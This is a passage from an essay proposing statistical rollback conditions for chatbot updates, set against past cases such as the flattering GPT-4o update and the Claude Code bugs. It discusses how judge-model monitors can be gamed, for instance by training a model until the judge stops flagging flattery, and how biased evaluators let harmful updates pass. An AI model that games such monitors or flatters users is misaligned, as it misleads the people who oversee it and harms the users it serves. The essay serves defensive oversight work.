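In this formula, r is the number of flags from the new version, s is the number from the old one, and n is the total. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number. The result compares two explanations of the flags, that the coin is fair and that it could have any bias. If the coin is fair, the result has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can stop when it reaches 20 and check which version has more flags.

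If the first eight flags all come from the new version, the evidence is 28 and the developer can stop at once. With 60 flags from the new version and 30 from the old one, the evidence is just over 20. At prevalences of 10% for the new version and 5% for the old, those counts are expected after 600 conversations from each. That is somewhat more than the 470 needed for a single planned test, but a severe regression would end the comparison much sooner. The method also still works when traffic rises or falls, because the change affects both groups.

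The other remedy is the cumulative sum rule, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for quality control in factories. It keeps a running score of how far recent results exceed what the developer is willing to tolerate:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

In this formula, xₜ is the day's result, k is an allowance that the rule subtracts every day, and h is the alarm level. Suppose the developer scores 100 conversations a day and normally finds about five sycophantic ones. It sets h at 8 and k at 7, which is roughly midway between the usual five and the ten it worries a regression would produce. In the example below, the regression begins on day 4.

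| Day | Sycophantic conversations out of 100 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 7 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 7 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 7 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 + 11 − 7 = 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 + 9 − 7 = 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 + 12 − 7 = 11 | 11, alarm |

When the score starts from zero, it takes 16 sycophantic conversations in a day to trigger an alarm, and no day in the table had that many. Three bad days in a row triggered the alarm. Resetting negative scores to zero also matters, because otherwise a few good months would push the score below zero and delay the alarm for a new regression.

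With these settings and a perfect judge, the rule raises a false alarm about once every five years and takes three or four days on average to detect a jump to 10%. It would usually take months to detect a rise to 6%, because the score would still tend to fall by one point a day. Lowering k or h would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

The cumulative sum doesn't need a second group of users, but it relies on a stable baseline. If the school holidays end and students ask more homework questions, the number of flags may change even though the model hasn't. The developer also has to set k from the judge's readings. With the imperfect judge described above, a normal day has 7.35 flags instead of five, so a rule with k at 7 would raise a false alarm within about two weeks. Applying the rule to the daily difference between the new version and a group still using the old one would remove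 most of the seasonal problem, but the developer would have to score twice as many conversations.

### Rules already in use

Netflix uses continuous testing in its canary releases, in which a small random group of users gets a new version of the app first. The test draws a margin of error around the full range of results in each group. It raises an alarm when the margins separate, and it ends the trial when they show that any remaining difference is smaller than a tolerance the developers set beforehand. In one trial, a fault kept videos from starting, and the test detected it in about 11 seconds. In another, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay in about 65 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, the company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The continuous test raised no false alarms in 100 simulated pairs.

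That protection makes the test less sensitive for a given amount of data. By the formulas in the paper, the margin around one group's results after 500 observations is about 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary test that allows the results to be checked only once. Netflix can tolerate this because it collects observations quickly. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a way to recover some of the lost speed by adjusting for other information about the devices in the trial. It also describes the usual response to a worse result, halting the release and going back to the previous version.

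A chatbot developer could copy most of this, including the random groups, the tolerance and the continuous test. Netflix's reason for comparing full distributions of results instead of averages also applies to chatbot behaviour. A slightly longer wait hardly matters to someone with a fast connection but may drive away someone whose videos already start slowly. An update to a chatbot could likewise make the most flattering answers, which might harm someone in distress, more common without changing the average level of flattery.

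This speed doesn't carry over to chatbots. A video app reports immediately whether a video has started, but a chatbot's fault may appear only after a long conversation or, as with the Claude Code caching bug, after an hour's break. No statistical method can detect a fault before the conversations that contain it have happened.

Google's practice is simpler and places more emphasis on who must do what. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample policy for a fictional online game that should answer 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so if the game receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 of them. Once it exceeds that number, the team must stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the calculation or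 the required action.

The policy also lists exceptions, such as that the team may continue working on new features if a company-wide network failure used up the budget. Writing exceptions down beforehand helps because people under pressure to release something will otherwise invent them. A chatbot developer might exempt a rise in flagged conversations that it can trace to a news event, provided the old version shows the same rise.

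This is a very good model for the form of a rollback condition, but it freezes further changes rather than requiring the team to withdraw the last one. Google Cloud (2018) warns that developers keep writing changes during a long freeze, and that these pile up and then cause a series of broken releases. The same post recommends counting errors over a rolling period, so that the team's response depends less on the date of an outage. If the budget restarts each month, a team could break the service on the 30th and have a full budget again two days later.

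Google Cloud describes a related policy with several steps. Automated alerts first warn the engineers who run the service. If they can't protect the target alone, they call in the developers. The engineers block releases once the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. Graded steps would suit monitoring of a model's behaviour, where early evidence is often weak. A small rise in flattery could lead to a larger sample, a clearer rise could halt the rollout, and a confirmed rise could trigger a rollback.

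An error budget as small as Google's 0.1% wouldn't work for chatbot flattery, because it requires counting errors almost perfectly. The judge described above wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations, so even if a chatbot never flattered anyone, its measured rate would be thirty times the budget.

### Medical devices that change after approval

In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can agree the criteria for future updates with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the device. Under the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, the methods and tests it will use, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan is optional, as FDA staff stressed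 in a webinar, but a manufacturer that has one must follow it. Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, departing from the plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law.

The tests need acceptance criteria fixed in advance. If a modified device fails them and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not make the change. It may retest only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without this restriction, a developer could eventually pass almost any update by repeating failed tests, for the same reason that fourteen looks produce a false alarm about half the time.

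The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version, so the original always remains a baseline. A chatbot developer could adopt this rule as is.

Most of the guidance concerns whether to make a change, so these criteria are closer to launch conditions than to rollback conditions. The agency also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after a change, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists "rollback criteria" among the update procedures in its summary. The agency sets no general numerical threshold for making a change or rolling one back. Each manufacturer proposes its own thresholds and the agency reviews them, whereas no one reviews such thresholds for a chatbot's behaviour.

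Medicine also has better reference standards. A biopsy can often settle whether a scan showed cancer, but no comparable test exists for flattery. The agency recognises that a reference standard can be wrong and asks whether its errors are independent of the device's. The same question is worth asking about judge models. A judge from the same company as the chatbot may share its bias towards praise, and would then miss the flattering answers it is supposed to catch.

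### Trials of automatic rollback

Researchers have tested rollback rules by planting faults, though mostly in simulated robots rather than chatbots. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-armed robot to put a peg into a hole. The robot's software went through 13 rounds of updates, and in three of them the researchers replaced the new version with a damaged one. An automatic rule restored the previous version whenever the robot's score fell more than 15% below the median of its last three results.

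The rule never reverted a good update. It caught nine of the twelve planted faults, missing all three in one of the four runs and none in the others. A developer with only one robot would therefore have had either all three faults caught or none.

In the fourth run, the scores fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% against the moving baseline, which was the median of the previous three results, so none of the drops reached the 15% threshold. Measured against the mean of those results, the last drop was 19.2%, which would have triggered the rule. For example, suppose the last three scores were 98, 100 and 124, and the next is 86.6. The drop is 13.4% from the median of 100, so the rule doesn't fire, but it would fire if the baseline were the mean of about 107, because the drop would then be 19%.

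A moving baseline can also make a fault harder to detect if the rule missed the previous one. The planted faults came three rounds apart, so a damaged version that the rule had missed was still among the last three results when the next fault arrived. Its low score could lower the median of those results, which would make the next fault look smaller. A fixed baseline doesn't have this problem, but it goes out of date as the robot improves.

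The threshold was also too close to the size of the faults. In follow-up tests, Qin and colleagues found that the strongest planted fault reduced performance by only about 18% on average in two of the four robots, and ordinary variation could easily bring a drop of that size below the 15% threshold. Weaker faults, which reduced performance by up to about 13%, never triggered the rule because it was set to tolerate losses of that size. A developer who sets such a threshold should know which losses it will ignore.

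The study also tried a launch gate, which tested each new version in 30 separate trials and rejected it if its score was more than 10% below the current one. The gate stopped all twelve faults. It also rejected 22.5% of the updates that the researchers hadn't damaged, and in one run it rejected half of them. Some of those updates may have been worse by accident, so the rejections may not all have been false alarms. The faults were so large that the gate was almost bound to catch them, so the rejection rate for undamaged updates is the more informative result.

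For a rollback to succeed, the fault must be detected and the old version must work when it returns. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) activated new versions of a simulated robot arm's skills, then disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, delayed movements or unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts, with 48 attempts in each of five runs. Using records from the full system, the researchers estimate that this rate would fall to 52% without monitoring after activation. When they re-ran the trials without monitoring, the results were within two percentage points of the estimate.

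A success rate of about four in five is low for a final safeguard, but the test was unusually hard because the disturbances were in the robot's surroundings and affected the old version too. A chatbot restored to an old snapshot normally gets much the same users and questions as before. Some of the damage may still remain, for example if the faulty version saved misleading notes in the chatbot's stored memory of a user. Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier configuration can't undo actions outside the system, such as a message that an AI agent has already sent.

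Some rules count how many previously correct answers a new version gets wrong instead of measuring its average score. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes a system that retrains small language models automatically and accepts a new version only if it gets at most two previously correct answers wrong. The limit is a fixed number because a percentage would allow more of these errors on a larger test. In the paper's benchmark, the system improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios, while simple retraining lost up to 43 points. But a fixed limit becomes very strict as the test grows. If chance alone makes a model get 1% of its previously correct answers wrong, the rule would reject about 8% of harmless updates on a test of 100 questions and more than 99% on a test of 1,000.

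All of these rules assume that the score is unbiased. Lonkar's simulation, from November 2026, tested what happens when it isn't. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns offered ten updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10. The naive rule accepted an update if there was statistical confidence that it improved the score by at least 0.05. But the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, so harmful updates looked like improvements of 0.15, and the rule adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns.

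The three exceptions are probably campaigns that had no harmful update to adopt. With ten updates, each with an even chance of being harmful, that should happen about once in 1,024 campaigns, or roughly three times in 3,000. More data didn't help, because a larger sample only narrows the estimate around the wrong value. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.10 or not at all, the naive rule adopted no harmful ones. The simulation doesn't measure how biased real judges are, but thumbs-up ratings of a flattering chatbot could plausibly produce this kind of error.

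Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample with a more trustworthy procedure, such as careful human review, to estimate the evaluator's bias and subtract it. With this correction, the rule adopted no harmful updates. It rejected between a quarter and a half of the beneficial ones when each sample had 5,000 cases, but none when each had 20,000. To reliably detect an effect 0.10 beyond the threshold, the method needs about 85,000 cases for the first update and 232,000 for the hundredth, because it divides a single 5% risk of error among all the updates a developer might ever test.

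The correction works only if the separate sample resembles the cases the evaluator will score. In Lonkar's final test, the evaluator's bias was 0.05 on the separate sample but 0.25 on the real cases, and the corrected rule adopted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by checking its judge on short, factual questions and then using it to monitor long conversations about people's relationships.

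## A draft rollback condition, tested on past cases

An alarm rule detects that a measurement has changed. A rollback condition must also specify who acts on the alarm, how quickly, and what the new version must achieve before it is redeployed. Researchers have published plans for withdrawing AI models since 2023, but most plans concern catastrophes, and none is complete enough for a chatbot developer to copy.

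### Existing proposals

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) bases its plan for deployed AI models on how security teams respond to break-ins. It lists ways to restrict a model after launch, from blocking individual users to switching it off, and treats the previous model as a fallback for customers. Under the plan, the developer sets thresholds beforehand, decides which restrictions run automatically, and writes down who may order the others. In one example, the threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers, and returns everyone else to the previous model.

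Their only numerical trigger appears in a fictional case. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit of 3% unsatisfactory responses cuts off most users, and the head of the security shift later orders a full shutdown while the chief executive is asleep. The limit is hard to reach if it is measured as a share of all answers. About 15% of answers are wrong in the first hour and 30% by the end of the second, but only a tenth of those reach a person who can rate them. Complaints could therefore make up at most 1.5% of all answers in the first hour and 3% at the end of the second. The limit works much better as a share of rated answers. Neither version would work for flattery, because users tend to rate flattering answers well.

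O'Brien and his co-authors leave open how to divide authority, when automatic limits should apply, and what tests a model must pass before it returns to service. They also doubt whether such corrections suit harms that build up without a clear incident. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), again calls for set thresholds and continuous monitoring.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model. In the worked example, the capability is giving a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, say over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky recommends acting when tests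 suggest that a model is close to having the capability, which leaves a margin for error. This form suits capabilities, which a developer can test before launch. It doesn't provide for a baseline or an observation window, and a condition based on a change in everyday behaviour needs both.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, add numbers to the same structure. They pair each risk indicator with a control indicator, so a model that reaches a set score on the first must have a set level of protection on the second. In their fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a specified level of security. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Every risk has a named owner, and a separate executive challenges the owner's decisions but does not make them. *Evaluating AI Providers'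 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws on this scheme to assess companies' published policies. Campos and colleagues want monitoring to continue after launch, but they say only that real incidents above a threshold "could induce new mitigations", which might or might not include a rollback.

Lonkar, who also ran the simulation of biased evaluators, proposed the scheme that comes closest to a rollback condition. It requires a limited release with an explicit stop condition, someone with the authority to stop the release, and a recovery procedure the developer has already tested. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer keeps the old version. Lonkar wrote the scheme for AI agents that modify themselves, and it leaves the choice of measures to each developer.

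### The draft

The following draft is for an update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. All the numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to set its own based on its traffic.

1. Measurement. The developer tracks the five measures in the table below. None of them uses ratings, return visits or any other sign of user approval. Tracking starts with the first user outside the company, including those in an A/B test, and ends 30 days after full release.
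2. Baseline. Two randomly chosen groups, each 1% of users, stay on older versions. One group keeps the immediate predecessor, and the other keeps a reference version that the developer replaces at most once a year. Both groups keep the old snapshot, system prompt, default settings and serving software, apart from security repairs.
3. Threshold. The new version fails if it crosses any limit in the table, compared with either group.
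4. Observation window. The table gives one for each measure. If a window yields too little data, the developer doesn't widen the rollout.
5. Decision-maker. The engineer on duty starts the rollback. Only the head of model safety or a named deputy can delay it, once, for at most 48 hours, by signing a written reason that the company publishes within a week. Neither of them may be responsible for usage or revenue targets.
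6. Action and deadline. The rollback starts within four hours of the alarm and finishes within another 24. Users return to the latest version that stays within the limits against the reference. If nobody knows which change is at fault, the engineers undo every change from the previous 14 days except security repairs, then restore them one at a time.
7. Re-release. The repaired version runs for 1% of users for seven days and stays within half of every limit. The developer also adds a test for the fault that caused the rollback.

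| Measure | How the developer obtains it | Limit | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A fixed judge model labels 2,000 random conversations a day from each version, one per user | 2 percentage points above baseline | Two days in a row |
| Giving in | The model answers 2,000 factual questions, once neutrally and once with a user's wrong opinion attached; two runs | 3 points more answers change | At launch, then weekly |
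| Task success | The model attempts 5,000 tasks; two runs | 2 points below baseline | At launch, then weekly |
| Lost context | A program counts sessions in which the model repeats a step it has finished, separately for 20 types of session | 1.5 times the baseline in any type | Two days in a row, with 2,000 sessions of that type from each version daily |
| Policy flags | An automatic classifier marks text that may break usage policies | 25% above baseline, both per answer and per word | One day, with at least 500 flags from each version |

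Suppose the judge model is as good as the imperfect one in the previous section, and 5% of the old version's conversations are flattering. The draft would then nearly always detect a rise to 10% after two days, but would take nine or ten days on average to detect a rise to 7%. If a new version is neither better nor worse on any measure, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the table during the 30 days is roughly 3%, assuming independent conversations. A developer that ships five updates a year would needlessly roll back a version about once every seven years.

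The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. In the robot trials by Qin and colleagues, a detailed performance score could show clear damage while the success rate stayed at zero. The 5,000 tasks should therefore be ones the old version sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

Counting repeated steps has a similar purpose. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) reports that when an AI agent stops taking a preparatory step, checks on its final results can miss the change, while checks on the record of its actions expose it. A programming assistant that forgets its own reasoning may still finish the job, but more slowly and with more corrections from the user.

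The reference version stops small losses from adding up unnoticed, but it eventually becomes outdated. Lonkar's solution is to test each new reference against the one it replaces and to fix the permitted loss beforehand, so the developer knows the maximum total decline. If the draft allows each new reference to be one point more flattering than the last, then after three replacements the current version can be at most five points more flattering than the original reference. Three of those points come from the replacements and two from the ordinary limit between a version and its reference. This assumes that the measure and the kind of conversation stay the same and that the tests estimate the differences correctly.

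### Harms that nobody listed

A fixed panel finds only the faults it measures, so the draft has a second route based on reports. The head of model safety must hold a review within 24 hours if either of these happens:

- Five unconnected users, or three experts, report the same fault, and a tester can reproduce it on the new version but not on its predecessor. The company's own testers count as experts.
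- A hundred unconnected users report the same fault within 48 hours, and nobody can reproduce it.

The review ends in a rollback, a new measurement with a limit and a result due within 48 hours, or a published reason for doing nothing. Trying to reproduce the fault on both versions filters out most everyday complaints. The draft includes the larger number because some real faults are hard to reproduce.

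O'Brien and his co-authors describe a stronger version of this idea, the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause work. Amazon similarly lets its customer support agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. For a chatbot, a forced review is safer than an automatic stop, because anyone could trigger the stop by writing five complaints.

### The draft against four cases

All four cases influenced the draft, so passing them is weaker evidence than catching the next regression would be, but hindsight can still reveal gaps in a rule. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses hindsight in a similar way. It imagines the conditions people might have written in 2020 for pausing AI development, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them without any pause.

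#### The GPT-4o update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025. If the update raised flattery by several points, the judge's samples from Thursday and Friday would have set off the alarm early on Saturday, and the rollback would have finished by Sunday morning. That is about two days sooner than OpenAI's actual rollback, which finished on Tuesday after a system prompt change late on Sunday. The draft condition might even have prevented the whole episode, because it also covers the small A/B test before launch, where good approval figures wouldn't have counted in the update's favor. The second route could also have worked before launch. The company's testers had already noticed the flattery, according to the New York Times investigation, and three of them would have been enough to force a review.

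OpenAI never published how much the flattery increased, so the draft condition might not have been met at all. A comparison with the March version alone would also have left that version's own flattery in place. If the reference had been the November 2024 snapshot, the condition might have flagged the March version weeks earlier. OpenAI would then have had to give up the March version's gains in mathematics and coding or explain in writing why it was keeping that version.

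#### The o4-mini snapshot

The draft condition would not have made this rollback much faster. OpenAI had already found a rise in content flags through its monitoring, and it reverted within a week. A one-day window might have saved a few days, depending on when the rise began.

The draft condition could have led to a different decision from OpenAI's, because the update was meant to change the length of answers. If flags rose by 50% per answer but stayed level per word, the snapshot would have stayed in use under the draft. That would have been right if the extra flags were false, but wrong if users were receiving more harmful text in each answer. A developer could reasonably add a manual check of a few hundred flagged answers to find out which was true.

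#### The Claude Code caching bug

The draft condition could have triggered an alarm after 27 March, the bug's second day, if it had included a separate count for sessions that had been idle for an hour. The engineers would then have undone all recent changes without waiting for a diagnosis, and users would have had a working version by about 29 March instead of 10 April.

But someone would have had to include idle sessions among the 20 types. Otherwise, a fault that doubles the rate of repeated steps in idle sessions reaches the limit of 1.5 only if at least half of all sessions are idle. Even with idle sessions as a separate type, the alarm might not have gone off, because an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If the bug affected only a quarter of idle sessions, doubling the rate in those sessions would have raised the rate for the whole type by 25%,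 half of what the draft requires. Quadrupling it would have raised the rate for the type by 75%, enough for an alarm.

The case also shows why the baseline groups must keep the old serving software. If Anthropic had held back only an old snapshot, both groups would have had the bug, and the difference between them would have been zero. Anthropic also had no better launch check available. When it later ran its automated code review on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 wasn't released until six days after the fix.

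#### The Claude Code word limit

A fixed set of tasks can be run without user traffic, so the draft condition could have caught this fault on the day of release, 16 April, four days before Anthropic removed the line. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, two runs of 5,000 tasks would detect it about 94% of the time. That holds only if the drop appears across the whole set, but only one of Anthropic's broader evaluations revealed it. In a set that mixes many kinds of task, a loss confined to one kind could be too small to detect in the average.

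Anthropic also released the word limit together with Opus 4.7. If the new model had scored four points higher on the tasks and the word limit had lowered the score by three, the combined release would still have beaten the old version by one point, and the draft condition would have allowed it. Anthropic added the same line to the prompt for Opus 4.6, so a comparison on that model would have measured the harm from the word limit alone. A developer that changes two layers on the same day therefore needs to test each change separately, which Anthropic has since promised to do for every line of the Claude Code system prompt.

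### Gaming, surprises and false alarms

When a measurement can cancel a launch, the people behind the launch have a reason to influence the result. Karnofsky saw this at Anthropic, where he led the redesign of its safety policy, and describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in February 2026. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also warns that people will meet the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable and ignore its purpose. A chatbot team could do that by training each version until the judge model no longer flags any flattery, which would leave only the flattery that the judge can't recognise.

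Several precautions make this harder. The people who train the model shouldn't see the judge's instructions or the test questions, and human reviewers should regularly check a sample of the judge's labels. Hossain and colleagues store their test set with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A developer could publish the hash at launch and later prove that it hadn't replaced the questions, without revealing them.

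The stakes are also much lower than in Karnofsky's case. A rollback sets the company back a few weeks on one update, so its staff have less reason to distort the result than if they faced a pause of several years. Karnofsky concludes that public targets work when they are ambitious but achievable, and returning to last month's chatbot within 28 hours is achievable.

Karnofsky's earlier Carnegie Endowment paper contains a more basic objection. It suggests that noticing and reacting may work better than advance commitments for harms that build up over many small incidents and are hard to anticipate. Behavioural regressions largely fit that description, but developers have now seen flattery, forgetfulness and lost quality often enough to list them. For faults they haven't seen, the second route commits them only to a prompt review, which is still noticing and reacting, but with a deadline. That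 route would fail for a harm that no user recognises, such as a slight and steady bias in advice, though no rule written in advance can be guaranteed to find one.

False alarms also harm users. An update that flatters users slightly more may give better medical answers too, and a rollback would take those away from everyone. O'Brien and his co-authors add that frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore real ones, and recommend mild responses to weak evidence and severe responses only to strong evidence. The draft's 3% false alarm rate includes only alarms caused by chance. It excludes cases where an update crosses a limit for a good reason, such as a news event that changes what users of the new version ask about.

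In such cases, the written delay gives the head of model safety 48 hours to weigh the gains against the loss, and the developer could review the recorded reasons over time to judge whether the limits are too strict. After 48 hours the draft condition requires a rollback anyway, which will sometimes be a mistake. The damage is limited because a good update can return after a week of testing on 1% of users. If the fault affects only one kind of conversation, the developer could send only those conversations to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this kind of routing with mixed results, so the developer should test the two versions together before relying on this approach.

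### Unsafe old versions, published limits and lasting effects

Rolling back may be worse than keeping the current model, because the old version might be easier to trick into helping with a cyberattack, or might have the same fault in a form nobody has noticed. In the fictional case with the 3% limit, the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether those models could behave the same way.

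This is a good reason to keep the old versions in use. Two groups of real users already run them under the draft, so the developer has current measurements and must keep fixing the versions' security flaws. This takes considerable work, because engineers have to maintain three versions. Lonkar recommends rehearsing the rollback and storing everything it would require, including the old settings, the versions of connected tools and the format of stored memories. If no earlier version is safe, the developer should switch off the affected function, and the draft would need a clause requiring this.

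Publication also creates a risk that people who prefer the old model will try to force a rollback by making the new one look bad. To move the flattery measure by two points, they would have to control about 2% of the accounts using the new version, because the judge reads only one conversation per user. On a service with 500 million users, that is around ten million accounts. Five false complaints would be much easier to produce, but they would lead only to a review, and only if a tester reproduced the fault.

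Publishing limits on misuse is riskier. O'Brien and his co-authors note that patient attackers already spread out their actions so that no single burst triggers an alarm, and a published number would help them do this. A developer could publish its limits for flattery and task success, and share its limits for weapons or hacking only with a regulator or auditor.

Lawyers will object that a company with a precise rule can be sued for breaking it, while a competitor with a vague rule can't. The draft reduces that risk by requiring a measurement, a deadline and a written reason, all of which the company controls, instead of promising that the chatbot will never flatter anyone. Business customers could also claim losses when a rollback breaks their software, so O'Brien and his co-authors advise developers to put the right to withdraw a model into their contracts. Some legal risk remains, and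 a company unwilling to accept any will probably not publish a rollback condition.

A company could also avoid a rollback by rewriting the rule. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition "if you can simply change the commitment any time". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy research group GovAI takes the opposite side on balance, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. Both points favour a modest rule that is hard to change, so the draft should apply any looser limit only to later versions of the model.

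The last objection is largely correct. Restoring an old version doesn't recall an email, refund a payment or remove a false belief from a user's mind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo outside actions, which is harder than most forms of rollback. Restoring an earlier state can also cause problems inside the software. *DART* (2026) found in tests with scheduling forms that returning to a saved state was not enough once later commitments depended on the work being undone. For instance, if an agent books a room and invites twelve people, restoring its earlier state deletes its record of the meeting without cancelling the invitations.

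The developer can label each note in memory with the version that wrote it, then hide or recheck a faulty version's notes after a rollback. The remedy for outside actions has to come before a rollback, so during the 30 days of tracking, the developer could require the user's confirmation for every payment, deletion or message to another person, even where the previous version didn't need it.
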